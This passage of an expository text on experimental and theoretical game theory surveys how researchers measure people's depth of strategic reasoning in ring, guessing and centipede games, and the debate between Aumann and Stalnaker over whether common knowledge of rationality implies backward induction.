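All these estimates depend on what level 0 does. To measure orders of rationality without assuming any level-0 behavior, Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used games that test each step separately. In these games, four players each choose one of three options at the same time. Player 1's payoff depends on Player 2's choice, Player 2's on Player 3's, Player 3's on Player 4's, and Player 4's on Player 1's, forming a ring. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, in which the three payoffs for each option correspond, in order, to the three possible choices of the player on whom they depend.

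| Player | Payoffs depend on | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2's choice of d, e or f | a: 80, 200, 120 | b: 0, 80, 160 | c: 180, 120, 60 |
| 2 | Player 3's choice of g, h or i | d: 140, 180, 40 | e: 200, 80, 140 | f: 0, 160, 180 |
| 3 | Player 4's choice of j, k or l | g: 200, 140, 80 | h: 160, 20, 180 | i: 0, 160, 160 |
| 4 | Player 1's choice of a, b or c | j: 120, 160, 140 | k: 80, 120, 100 | l: 60, 100, 80 |

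Player 4 does best with j whatever Player 1 does, so she only needs to be rational to choose it. If Player 3 believes she is rational, he chooses g, which pays 200 against j. Player 2 needs a third step of reasoning to expect g and choose e, and Player 1 needs a fourth to expect e and choose a.

Somebody might choose a or e by luck, so Kneeland added a second game in which only Player 4's payoffs change. Suppose j and l swap payoffs in the table. Player 4 should now choose l, so Player 3's best reply is h, Player 2's is d, and Player 1's is c. Every participant played both games from all four positions, making eight choices.

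The method relies on what Kneeland calls an exclusion restriction, the assumption that people do not respond to payoffs that matter only through steps of reasoning they do not take. A person of order one in Player 3's position has the same payoffs in both games and no belief about Player 4's rationality that would make her new payoffs relevant, so he chooses the same option twice. A person in this position who moves from g to h has taken the second step. Someone of order two makes the right switch as Player 4 and Player 3 but chooses the same option in both games as Player 2 and Player 1. Someone of order four switches in all four positions. Kneeland allowed one departure from these patterns when classifying each person.

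By this measure, 93% of participants were rational, 71% were of order two or higher, 44% of order three or higher, and 22% of order four or higher. If the same proportions held for Ann and Bob's game, 22% of people in Ann's place and 44% in Bob's would find the solution by reasoning, and both would do so in about one pair in ten. With only four players in the ring, the experiment could not show how many of the 22% were of an order higher than four.

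### When the game affects the count

Zhao and Charles Sprenger repeated the experiment with 200 participants in San Diego and got a similar distribution. They then changed the payoffs of Players 1, 2 and 3 so that each had one tempting option, with the highest average payoff and no risk of getting nothing. The chain of reasoning never leads to this option. Player 4 kept the same dominant option, and each order of rationality still allowed the same choices, so in theory the measured orders should not have changed.

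| Share of participants of at least | Kneeland | Zhao, original payoffs | Zhao, new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| Order 2 | 71% | 68.5% | 16% |
| Order 3 | 44% | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Order 4 | 22% | 18.5% | 0% |

As Player 4, 95% of participants still chose the dominant option, so they had not simply become confused. But 80% chose the tempting option as Player 1 in both versions of the modified game. The rank correlation between a person's order in the original games and in the modified ones was only 0.11. The two classifications agreed for 27.5% of people, compared with the 20% expected from random assignment to five categories.

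A person who expects Player 3 to give in to temptation, and plays the best reply, looks less sophisticated than they are. Zhao and Sprenger expected this, so before collecting the data they registered a second way of counting steps that starts from the tempting options. This second count raised the correlation to 0.35. The ring games therefore measure something that carries over to a new game, but the measure isn't much use for prediction unless the researcher knows what people will find tempting in that game.

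Cerigioni and colleagues made a different criticism, that the ring itself may help people reason. The payoffs run from Player 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, which is also the order in which a player has to think about the others, so the table may lead people to consider others' beliefs when they otherwise would not. They also doubted the exclusion restriction, because Wooyoung Lim and Siyang Xiong had people play the ring games repeatedly and found that up to 77% chose differently at least once. If people change their choices when no payoff has changed, a switch between Kneeland's two games is less informative than it appears.

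The e-ring game is an alternative in which two players each receive one or two messages. Player 2 receives either the same number as Player 1 or one more. Each player's payoffs depend on how many messages they receive, and a player is sometimes unsure how many the other has.

The reasoning starts with Player 1 when she has two messages, because she then has a dominant option. When Player 2 has two messages, he must consider that Player 1 may have one or two. When Player 1 has one message, she must consider that Player 2 may have one or two. When Player 2 has one message, he knows that Player 1 also has one, and he needs all the previous steps to work out what she will do. The game tests four orders, as a ring of four players does, but its payoffs suggest more than one line of reasoning, and players have to find the right one themselves.

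In 2018, 229 engineering students in Madrid played ring games, e-ring games, two ordinary games with four options per player and several versions of the guessing game. For each type of game, the researchers assigned each student the highest order consistent with all their choices, without using the exclusion restriction. Among the 48 students who showed at most order one in at least two of the three other games, 20.8% were assigned order four in the ring games and 8.3% in the e-ring games. Students who played the ring games first also had an average order in the e-ring games 9.8% higher than those who played the ring games second, possibly because they had learned from the ring games.

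This supports the suspicion that ring games prompt people to reason more deeply than they otherwise would, but the effect does not hold across the whole sample. Among all 229 students, 139 reached at least order two in the e-ring games and only 116 did so in the ring games. The ring games produced higher orders among students who seemed to reason less deeply in other games, so it would be rash to conclude that Kneeland's percentages are too high in general.

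Games that do not test each step of reasoning can make people's order of reasoning look higher. Of 52 students who showed an order of at most one in both the ring and the e-ring games, 84.6% made guesses in the two-thirds game that implied an order of two or more. Any guess of 44 or less implies this, including the 33 of a level-1 player, who expects others to guess randomly. When the target was one-third of the average, the figure fell to 38.5%, because a guess must then be much lower to survive the second round of elimination.

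### Whether depth is a stable trait

The evidence that people reach the same order from one game to the next is poor, which makes it less useful to know that 44% of a sample reached order three in one game. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested people in 2015 with four undercutting games, in which a player gains by choosing just below the opponent, and six two-person guessing games. According to Zhao, they found some consistency among the undercutting games, little among the guessing games, and no correlation between the levels people showed in the two families. Wang and colleagues list 2024 work by David Cooper and co-authors among the studies that found limited stability across games. In the 2019 version of their paper, Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues reported no evidence that individuals kept the same order across their four kinds of game.

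Such instability may be real, because people can think harder about one game than another or expect more of one opponent than another. It may also come from misreading their choices. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by collecting people's reasons. Participants were paired, and each sent their partner a suggested choice with a message arguing for it. The message was the only way to influence the partner, so participants had an incentive to explain their reasoning. Assistants who knew the level-k model then used the messages to estimate the lowest and highest level each person might be at.

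Each participant played the two-thirds game and a game with ten boxes in a row, which contained 19, 18 and so on down to 11, and then 20 at the right-hand end. A team received the number of points in its box, plus 20 if its box was immediately to the left of the other team's. If a level-0 player takes the 20, level 1 takes the 11 beside it, worth 31 with the bonus, level 2 takes the 12, and so on up to level 9, which takes the 19. Of the 72 participants, 47 suggested 19 or 20, and the model, taken literally, would put everyone who suggested 19 at level 9.

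The messages pointed to a simpler explanation. The assistants firmly placed 31 people at level 0. Only 12 of them suggested 20, eight suggested 19, and the rest were spread over the other boxes. The best choice against players who behave this way is 19, so a level 1 player chooses it.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between choices in the two games. For the levels that the assistants had inferred from the messages, the correlation was 0.26 using the lowest plausible levels and 0.27 using the highest, and neither is quite significant at the 5% threshold. These results suggest that some of the instability in earlier studies came from wrong assumptions about level 0, but the correlations are much too weak to show that people have a fixed depth of reasoning.

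### What a choice leaves open

People who reason to different depths can make the same choice, even when the researcher correctly assumes how level-0 players behave. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied 394 students who played the Prisoners' Dilemma repeatedly, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. In a single round, every level above 0 defects, so defecting doesn't distinguish those levels. Gill and Rosokha instead had the students choose one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting or copying what the other player did in the previous round.

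Two students may both decide always to defect, but for different reasons. One may expect opponents to pick strategies at random, which is a level-1 belief, while the other expects opponents always to defect, which is a level-2 belief. So the researchers also asked students what strategies they expected from others, and classified each student by both her own strategy and her expectations. They could place a substantial share of the students at level 1 or level 2. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 rather than level 1, and the same was true of students in the last of the 25 repeated games compared with the first. Experience seemed to deepen reasoning here, unlike in Nagel's four rounds of guessing, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

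Low guesses in the two-thirds game can also have mundane explanations. Cerigioni and colleagues point out that a guess of 17 is consistent with order four but could also be the player's birthday. Even an equilibrium choice does not show that a player has reasoned well about the others. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments by entrants to the German contest who had worked out that repeated reasoning leads to 0. Twenty-one of these entrants named a number between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts, but they could win only if thousands of other readers had reasoned the same way. The researchers suggest that they wrongly assumed others think as they do.

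The other 29 knew the equilibrium and deliberately guessed higher. A researcher who saw only their guesses would have counted them as shallow reasoners, though they had followed the argument to its end and doubted that others would. Most of them still overestimated how far others would reason, since 19 of the 29 named a number below 10 and the winning guess was 14.7.

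## Whether shallow reasoning reflects limited ability or doubts about others

Some people take few steps of reasoning because they cannot take more. Others could take more but doubt that their opponents will, like the German readers who knew the equilibrium of the guessing game and deliberately chose a higher number. Both groups may make the same choice, but they pose different problems for common belief in rationality. If people cannot reason beyond two or three steps, the assumption does not describe anyone, however highly they think of each other. If they can but doubt that others are rational, the assumption still fails, and theorists need to explain what players believe instead.

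The obvious ways of telling limited ability from doubts about others do not work well. Asking people what they think others think may prompt them to reason further than they otherwise would. Researchers have also compared how people play against stronger and weaker opponents, such as chess grandmasters and students, but a person may expect different choices from the two groups while reasoning equally deeply about both.

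### Players with a method who may not be rational

In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (2023), Friedenberg and Kneeland found a way to distinguish limited ability from doubts about others using choices alone. They call a player strategic if she has some method for deciding how to play, whether or not it maximizes her expected payoff. Rational players are therefore strategic, but so are some irrational ones, such as their example of someone who always picks an option that could pay 6 because 6 is her lucky number.

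Working out what a strategic but not rational player will do takes the same kind of thinking as working out what a rational player will do. A person's strategic bound is the number of steps she satisfies in the sequence "I am strategic, I believe you are strategic, I believe you believe I am strategic", and so on. It is never lower than her order of rationality. If it is higher, she has reasoned about others beyond the point where she stopped believing in their rationality, so limited ability cannot explain why she stopped believing in it.

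In an illustration, two people play two games. Player 1 has the same four rows of payoffs in both games, but the rows have different labels.

| Player 1's payoffs if Player 2 chooses A, B, C, D | Label in the first game | Label in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 15, 18, 16 | A | D |
| 15, 14, 15, 15 | B | B |
| 6, 4, 14, 8 | C | A |
| 12, 2, 2, 10 | D | C |

Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games.

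| Player 1's choice | Player 2 gets from A | Player 2 gets from B | Player 2 gets from C | Player 2 gets from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| **B** | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| **C** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| **D** | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Player 1's first row is better than the others whatever Player 2 does, so a rational Player 1 chooses A in the first game and D in the second. A Player 2 who is sure of this chooses B in the first game and A in the second. If he thinks she has no method at all, he has no reason to expect her choice to change with the labels, so he chooses the same option in both games.

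Now suppose he thinks there is a four-fifths chance that she is rational and a one-fifth chance that she follows her lucky number and would therefore choose C in the first game and A in the second. In the first game, D is worth 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 to him and B is worth 13.2, so he chooses D. In the second game, his best choice is still A. Someone who chooses D and then A has thought about what Player 1 would choose given her payoffs, but is not certain that she is rational. His strategic bound is two, and his order of rationality is one.

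Friedenberg and Kneeland assigned each person the highest order of rationality and the lowest strategic bound that fitted their choices. For example, they count a Player 2 who chooses B and then A as having order two, although he would make the same choices if he thought there was a 5% chance of the lucky number. The method should therefore understate the gap between the rationality and strategic bounds.

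### How many people show a gap

In the experiment, 295 undergraduates in London played a four-player version online. This ring game was run like Kneeland's, except that each player had four options and Player 1 had the dominant option. Friedenberg and Kneeland could classify 267 of the students, and nearly all the others had chosen a dominated option.

| Strategic bound | Order of rationality 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
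|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | – | – |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 3 | 44 |

Half of these students had a strategic bound of four, but only 44 had an order of rationality of four. 159 of them (60%) had a higher strategic bound than order of rationality, so limited ability cannot explain why their belief in others' rationality went no deeper.

A student might also switch options by mistake. To check this, Friedenberg and Kneeland rearranged and relabelled Player 1's rows differently for about half the students. This changed neither the other players' payoffs nor the solution, so mistakes alone should have led to the same choices in both treatments. But among students with a strategic bound of at least two, 28% chose C and then A as Player 2 in one treatment and 1% did so in the other. The share of students with a gap was 67% in the first treatment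 and 51% in the second.

Mistakes therefore cannot explain all the switching, but they may explain some of it. A student who plays sensibly as Players 1 and 2 and then accidentally chooses differently in the two games as Player 4 gets a strategic bound of four, so one slip can create a gap. The statistical test did not detect a difference between the treatments for Players 3 and 4. The 60% figure is a minimum only if these switches were deliberate.

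### What people may believe instead

Friedenberg and Kneeland also tested a more specific idea, the heuristic beliefs model. It assumes that a player thinks an opponent is either rational or follows a simple rule. The rules are to look for the highest possible payoff, the highest guaranteed payoff or the highest total, and the player considers an irrational option less likely if the rules rank it lower. The model fitted 88% of the students who never chose a dominated option. About three-quarters of the possible pairs of choices for Player 2 do not fit the model, but students with a strategic bound of at least two rarely chose them, which makes switching by mistake a less likely explanation. The experiment cannot show which rule people had in mind, since all three rank Player 1's options in the same order.

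The model may explain why measured orders of rationality change so much from one game to another. In one treatment, Player 2 must be at least 77% sure that Player 1 will choose her dominant option before he plays the solution. In the other, 58% can be enough. If people are equally doubtful in both, more of them will look like deep reasoners in the second treatment, and 22% did show an order of four there, compared with 11% in the first. The required certainty is lower still in Kneeland's original games, where 76% of rational participants played the solution in this position. It is highest in the games to which Zhao and Sprenger added tempting options, where fewer than 18% did. These experiments differ in other ways too, but their results rank as the model predicts.

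The doubts also seem to have been reasonable. Among students with a strategic bound of four, those with a gap would have averaged £14.61 against the choices participants actually made. The 44 without a gap, who played the full solution, would have averaged £13.31, since a player who expects everyone to be rational does worse if many of them are not.

### When another player can see before choosing

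Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, approached the question by making one belief unnecessary. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on Bob's choice, Bob's depends on Charlie's, and Charlie has a dominant option. If they all choose at once, Ann can find her best option only if she believes that Bob believes that Charlie is rational. If Bob chooses last, after seeing Charlie's choice, she only needs to believe that Bob and Charlie are rational, but she still has to work through all three players' payoffs.

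Someone who fails in Ann's position when everyone chooses at once may succeed when Bob chooses last. If so, she could follow the reasoning but doubted what Bob would believe. If she fails both times, Jin concludes that she has reached the limit of her ability.

Jin analysed the choices of 179 students at Berkeley, who played four-player games of both kinds.

| Order shown when all choose at once | Students | Limited by ability | Limited by belief | Other |
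|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Three | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short questions with tempting wrong answers. Among students of order two, those limited by belief did much better on it than those limited by ability, which supports the classification. There was no clear difference between the two groups among students of order three.

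The classification is fairly rough. When everyone chose at once, only 37% of the students either matched a predicted pattern exactly or were plainly irrational, so Jin allowed one departure in eight choices in those games and three in twenty over all the games. Jin also measured whether people could follow a chain of payoffs, which may be easier than thinking about what one person believes about another. Some of the students Jin classified as limited by their beliefs rather than their ability may therefore be unable to reason about beliefs about beliefs.

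Jin found that about half of the students at these orders could go no further. This can be consistent with Friedenberg and Kneeland's results, because the two tests require different things. A student may well respond to an opponent's payoffs in some reasonable way, which is enough to show a gap, but fail to find the correct best reply at every link in the chain, which Jin's test requires.

### Playing against computers known to be rational

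Another way to remove doubts about opponents is to have people play against computers. In 2020 and 2021, researchers had 293 students at National Taiwan University play ring games and two-person guessing games. In the guessing games, a player names a number from 1 to 100 and earns more the closer it is to a given fraction of the opponent's number, so the equilibrium is for both to name 1. The researchers told participants that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, believed that every participant did the same, and believed that every participant believed this of the computers.

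The students also played against choices that other students had made earlier in the experiment. In both conditions, a student's choices changed only that student's own earnings, so fairness should not have affected the comparison.

Students reasoned further against the computers than against the earlier choices. In the three ring positions that required more than one step, the share who played the solution was 10 to 15 percentage points higher, and in the guessing games the share who named 1 was 13 to 16 points higher. In the guessing games, 30% of students showed order four against the computers and 16% against the earlier choices. Doubts about other people had kept these students from showing some of their ability.

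But about 70% of the students were still below order three against the computers when classified by the lower of the orders they showed in the two families of games. Since the instructions had described rational opponents in detail, doubts about others are a much less likely explanation for these students' shallow reasoning. However, the instructions may have confused some students and given others hints about how to solve the games. If they gave hints, the experiment overstates what people can do unaided.

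Orders were also more stable against the computers. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that a student's orders in the two families of games were unrelated when students played against computers, but not when they played against earlier choices by people. This suggests that some of the instability in earlier studies came from changing beliefs about opponents. But only 38% of students showed the same order in both families. Most students who showed order two in the ring games showed only order one in the guessing games. The researchers suspect that many students at the middle orders were only avoiding dominated options.

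The results support the view that many people can take more steps of reasoning than they usually do. They do not show that people have common belief in rationality, because the researchers created that belief by describing the computers to the students. When the same students faced choices made by people, they again played as if their opponents might not be rational.

### Depth that depends on what is at stake

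The experiments so far treat ability as a fixed limit, but people may think harder when more depends on it. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, propose a model in which people act as if they weighed the effort of each further step of reasoning against its benefit. The effort depends on how good a person is at this kind of reasoning, and the benefit depends on the payoffs of the game. Suppose someone would need to gain at least $2 to make the effort of a third step. If the step could gain her only $1, she stops after two. If the experimenter makes all the payoffs five times as large, the third step could gain her $5, so she takes it.

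A player's choice then depends both on how far she can reason and on how far she thinks her opponent reasons. If she expects the opponent to stop early, she replies to that shallower reasoning, although she could go further. If she thinks the opponent reasons further than she can, her own limit determines her choice, because she cannot work out a reply to reasoning she cannot follow.

Alaoui and Penta tested the model with versions of the 11–20 game, in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus a bonus for naming exactly one less than the opponent. They varied the payoffs, the opponents, and what people believed about their opponents' beliefs, and the results strongly supported the model. If the model is right, a person has no fixed number of reasoning steps. An experiment with small prizes may understate how far people would reason about a large contract,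 and common belief in rationality would be most plausible where thinking is easy and the stakes are high.

This experiment does not show how often common belief in rationality fails because, as Friedenberg and Kneeland point out, choices that the level-k model attributes to shallow reasoners can be rationalizable in 11–20 games. A player who names 20 may be a level-0 player who has not thought about the opponent, or a careful player who thinks the opponent will very probably name 11, leaving little chance of the bonus.

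### Downward rationalizability

The level-k model fixes how deeply a player expects others to reason. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, keep only the idea that people expect others to reason less deeply than they do. Under their concept of downward rationalizability, a player at any level above 0 may choose a best reply to any mixture of play by lower levels. They treat depth of reasoning as a characteristic that players can be uncertain about, like an opponent's costs. A player who stops reasoning early can then be rational if she expects others to stop even earlier.

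Liu and Ziegler (2026) use a small game in *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* to show how such beliefs can lead to choices that common belief in rationality rules out. Bob chooses a row and Ann a column, and Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Z is strictly dominated, so Bob plays C if he believes that Ann is rational, and Ann plays Y if she expects him to play C. But if a level-0 Ann would play Z, a level-1 Bob plays D, and a level-2 Ann, who expects this, plays X. Both maximize their expected payoffs given their beliefs, although X and D are not rationalizable.

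Under downward rationalizability, limited depth rules out none of the choices that common belief in rationality allows, unless the theorist assumes something about how level-0 players behave. A player at any level above 0 could make any rationalizable choice, given suitable level-0 behaviour. Liu and Ziegler therefore also consider a stricter version, in which players above level 1 reply only to opponents at level 1 or higher. Even this version can exclude a rationalizable choice only if each player has at least four options and the players have at least nine in total.

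In their smallest example, two options are worth choosing only if a player thinks the opponent might play either of two particular moves. Whatever the starting point, at least one of those moves never comes up in the reasoning. Replacing common belief in rationality with limited depth of reasoning therefore adds little precision without a good account of how people think non-strategic players behave.

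All these models assume that people never expect an opponent to reason further than they do. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2025) tested this assumption with two games. In the first, the opponent has a dominant option, so a participant who believes the opponent is rational knows what to expect. In the second, the participant has to work out how the opponent reasons. The researchers chose the payoffs so that a participant who believes the opponent is rational, and reasons as the models assume, should value the second game more. A participant who believes the opponent is rational but cannot tell what a rational opponent would do in the second game may prefer the first.

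Participants chose an option in each game and then reported how much playing it was worth to them. About half of the choices did not fit the models, and the figure was 64% among participants who believed that the opponent was rational. These participants are at least of order two, but believing that the opponent is rational doesn't give them a definite prediction.

It is less clear that participants consider the opponent cleverer than themselves. They faced both an economics PhD student and an undergraduate, and about 72% reasoned the same way against both, judged by whether their choices fitted the models. Roughly 12% made choices that fitted the models only against the undergraduate, as one would expect if they thought the PhD student would outthink them, but roughly 16% made choices that fitted only against the PhD student.

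## Backward induction and the problem of surprising moves

When players take turns, unlike when they choose at the same time, one player's move can contradict what another believed about him while the game is still going on. She then has to decide what to believe instead. Backward induction assumes that such a surprise does not change what players expect of each other later in the game. Since the 1980s, game theorists have argued about whether common knowledge of rationality justifies that assumption.

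### A game of three moves

Much of the argument concerns the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in the early 1980s. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. Here is a three-move version, with player 1's payoff listed first.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs after stopping | Result of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Player 1 | 1, 0 | Player 2 moves |
| Second | Player 2 | 0, 2 | Player 1 moves again |
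| Third | Player 1 | 3, 1 | The game ends with 2, 4 |

At the third move, player 1 gets 3 by stopping and 2 by passing, so he stops. Player 2 therefore expects 1 from passing at the second move and 2 from stopping, so she stops. Player 1 then expects 0 from passing at the first move and 1 from stopping, so he stops. Player 1 ends up with 1 and player 2 with 0, although both would do better if the game reached the third move.

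In every Nash equilibrium of this game, player 1 stops before player 2 can move, but player 2's plan can differ. Since she never moves, she loses nothing by planning to pass with some probability, and player 1 still does best to stop as long as that probability is at most one third. Subgame perfection requires her to plan to stop for certain. The refinement therefore affects only what she would do after a pass that never happens, but player 1 needs to know what she would do in order to decide whether to pass.

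### Why a surprised player might pass

Suppose player 1 passes at the first move, and player 2 thinks he will pass again with probability *p*. Passing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to her and stopping is worth 2, so she should pass if *p* is at least one third. She has some reason to think it might be, because player 1 has just made a move that backward induction rules out and may do so again.

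Player 1 can foresee this. If he thinks player 2 will pass with probability *r*, then passing and stopping at the third move is worth 3*r* to him, which is at least as good as the 1 he gets by stopping immediately if *r* is at least one third. A rational player 1 may therefore pass because player 2 might take him for someone who will pass again.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use a version of the game with slightly different payoffs and the same two thresholds. They trace the paradox to work by Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny in the 1980s. They also discuss Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden's argument about the Prisoners' Dilemma played for a known number of rounds. Backward induction implies that both players always defect, because neither gains from cooperating in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round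 before, and so on back to the first. Pettit and Sugden found this implausible because a player might cooperate early to show a willingness to continue, and the other might respond by cooperating for a while.

### What Aumann proved

Robert Aumann took the opposite side in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that players in a game of perfect information reach the backward-induction outcome if they have common knowledge of rationality.

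1. Players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Aumann also assumed that the payoffs contain no ties, although according to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) it is enough to exclude ties between outcomes that a player's own choice could decide.
2. There is a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies a complete strategy for every player, including moves at points that play does not reach in that state. Players know their own strategies.
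3. Knowledge means certainty about something true, and it refers to what the players know at the start of the game.
4. A player is rational at a decision point unless he knows of another strategy that would give him more from that point on.
5. Players are rational in this sense at all their decision points, even those they know play will not reach. Aumann called this substantive rationality.
6. The fifth premise is common knowledge.

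In the three-move game, player 1 knows that he would get 3 by stopping at the third move and 2 by passing, so his strategy must be to stop there. Player 2 knows that he is rational, so she knows that he would stop. Stopping at the second move would give her 2 and passing would give her 1, so her strategy must be to stop. Player 1 knows this too, and he stops at the first move.

Player 2 also knows that she will never get to move, but the fifth premise still requires her to have a plan that is sensible given what she knows at the start, when she is certain that player 1 is rational. Aumann's critics doubted that this was the right knowledge to use.

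### A move that refutes the premise

Suppose that both players are rational, that each knows the other is, and that player 1 also knows that player 2 knows player 1 is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is enough for player 1 to stop at the first move. Cristina Bicchieri and Reny pointed out that the reasoning breaks down if we add one more layer, so that player 2 also knows what player 1 knows. She can then work out that he will stop. If he passes, she has to give up something she thought she knew, possibly that he is rational. But her reason for stopping at the second move was that he, being rational, would stop at the third.

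Without the extra layer, a pass need not make player 2 doubt that player 1 is rational. She can suppose that he passed because he expected her to pass. She still expects him to stop at the third move, so she stops. Fewer layers of knowledge give backward induction firmer support than common knowledge does. In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, Bicchieri argued that assuming common knowledge makes the theory of a game inconsistent at some point in the game, and that backward induction does not need the assumption. But this defence is awkward because it works only if player 2 does not know too much about player 1.

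Reny proved the stronger result that common knowledge of rationality can hold at every point of a game only if the backward-induction moves lead through every point. This is true only of trivial games, and the centipede is not one of them. Ken Binmore had already questioned in 1987 whether rational players must follow backward induction. In a later working paper, he wrote that his claim had become generally accepted, at least for play after someone had departed from backward induction.

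### Aumann's reply

Aumann rejected the argument that a pass undermines the reasoning against passing. He uses "common knowledge" to mean common knowledge at the start of the game, and if the players have it at that point, player 1 does not pass. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) gave a second proof, which assumes only that players choose rationally when they actually have to move. This was to avoid disputes about what players would do at points that play does not reach.

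The proof starts from the last point that play could reach. Suppose play could reach the third move. Player 1 would stop there because he is rational, and player 2 knows this from the start. So when she passed at the second move, she knew that passing would give her 1 and stopping would give her 2, which made passing irrational. Play therefore cannot reach the third move. Player 1 knows this too, so he knows that player 2 would stop if he passed, leaving him with 0 instead of 1. So play cannot reach the second move either.

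For this proof, Aumann has to judge player 2 by what she knows when she moves. In one of his examples, she does not know at the start which of two situations she is in. In the first, player 1 will pass and then stop. In the second, he will stop at once, but he would pass at the third move if he got there. Passing is a mistake in the first situation and would be a good reply in the second, so at the start she does not know that stopping is better. Judged by that knowledge, she can rationally plan to pass, and in the first situation both players pass. But once player 1 has passed, she knows she is in the first situation and should stop.

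The second proof answers the objection that Aumann relied on what players would do at unreached points, but only for the centipede game. He acknowledged that in other games, common knowledge that players choose rationally at the points they reach does not always lead to the backward-induction outcome.

Both proofs also require a strong sense of "knowledge". Player 2's knowledge that player 1 is rational must be true, and in the second proof she must still have it after he passes. Aumann noted that the theorem also holds when players maximize expected payoff, but warned that knowledge must still mean absolute certainty rather than belief with probability 1. This is a demanding premise, even for ideal opponents. Replicating an opponent's reasoning gives a player good grounds for a firm belief about him, but he can still make a surprising move.

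### What player 2 would believe

Player 1 also needs to consider moves he will not make. Stalnaker (1996) observes in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that deliberation always involves reasoning about what would happen in situations the person knows will never arise. To see that passing is a bad idea, player 1 must ask what player 2 would do if he passed, which depends on what she would then believe.

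Aumann proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker proved that it does not. Both theorems are correct, and Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that Aumann and Stalnaker interpret the phrase "if the player were to reach this point, the player would be rational there" differently. Aumann judges every planned move by what the players know in the actual state of the world, while Stalnaker judges a move at an unreached point by what the players would believe if they got there, which may differ from what they actually know.

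To model what would happen if play reached a given point in the game, Stalnaker and Halpern choose a replacement state for each state and point. In the replacement state, play reaches the point, and the players' strategies from there on are the same as in the original state. If play already reaches the point in the original state, the replacement is that same state. Otherwise, what the players know may differ between the two states.

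Suppose the players have identical interests, as in an example that Halpern uses. Both get 2 if player 1 stops at the first move, 1 if player 2 stops at the second, 0 if player 1 stops at the third, and 3 if nobody stops. Backward induction leads them to pass every time. But suppose player 2's strategy is to stop at the second move, and player 1 knows this. Player 1 then stops at the first move and gets 2 instead of 1.

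If player 1 did pass, he would be settling for 1 when he could have had 2. Player 2 could then reasonably wonder whether he might also make a mistake at the third move and leave them both with 0, so it is not irrational for her to stop. Every planned move is therefore rational in Stalnaker's sense, and the players can have common knowledge of this, yet they miss the outcome they both like best. In Aumann's sense, player 2's plan is irrational, because she knows at the start that player 1's strategy is to pass at the third move.

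Stalnaker's reading seems the right one for deciding what player 1 should do. Player 1 needs to predict what player 2 will do after seeing him pass, and her earlier beliefs matter only if she still holds them. Aumann's reading makes sense as an account of which plans the players can endorse before the game begins, and some later writers have interpreted his theorem this way. Binmore, who had long disagreed with Aumann, accepted in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that the theorem can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

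### Common belief at the start only

A theorist can avoid the problem of knowledge by assuming only that the players begin with common belief in rationality. Dekel and Siniscalchi first consider players who must commit to their plans in advance, for example by handing them to a machine. Common belief in rationality then rules out only player 1's plan to pass twice. Player 2 may plan to pass if she is sure that player 1 will stop at once, because she then expects her plan not to matter.

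One may object that player 2 would regret this plan if she actually had to move. So suppose that each choice must be the best one given what the player would believe when making it. Players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but after an event they had given probability zero, they may adopt any new belief that fits what they have seen. In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that even under this stricter definition, common belief in rationality at the start of the game does not imply backward induction.

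Dekel and Siniscalchi illustrate his result with a few imaginary characters, each with their own beliefs.

| Character | Belief at the start | Belief after a surprising pass | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious player 1 | Player 2 is the firm one | – | Stop at once |
| Bold player 1 | Player 2 is the trusting one | – | Pass, then stop |
| Irrational player 1 | – | – | Pass twice |
| Firm player 2 | Player 1 is the cautious one | Player 1 is the bold one | Stop |
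| Trusting player 2 | Player 1 is the cautious one | Player 1 is the irrational one | Pass |

Suppose the bold player 1 meets the trusting player 2. He passes because he correctly expects her to pass. She had expected him to stop, so she concludes that he is irrational and will pass again, and she passes, hoping to get 4. He then stops, so he gets 3 and she gets 1. Both are rational. At the start, each also believes that the other is rational, that the other believes the same, and so on, because none of the four rational characters initially expects to meet the irrational one.

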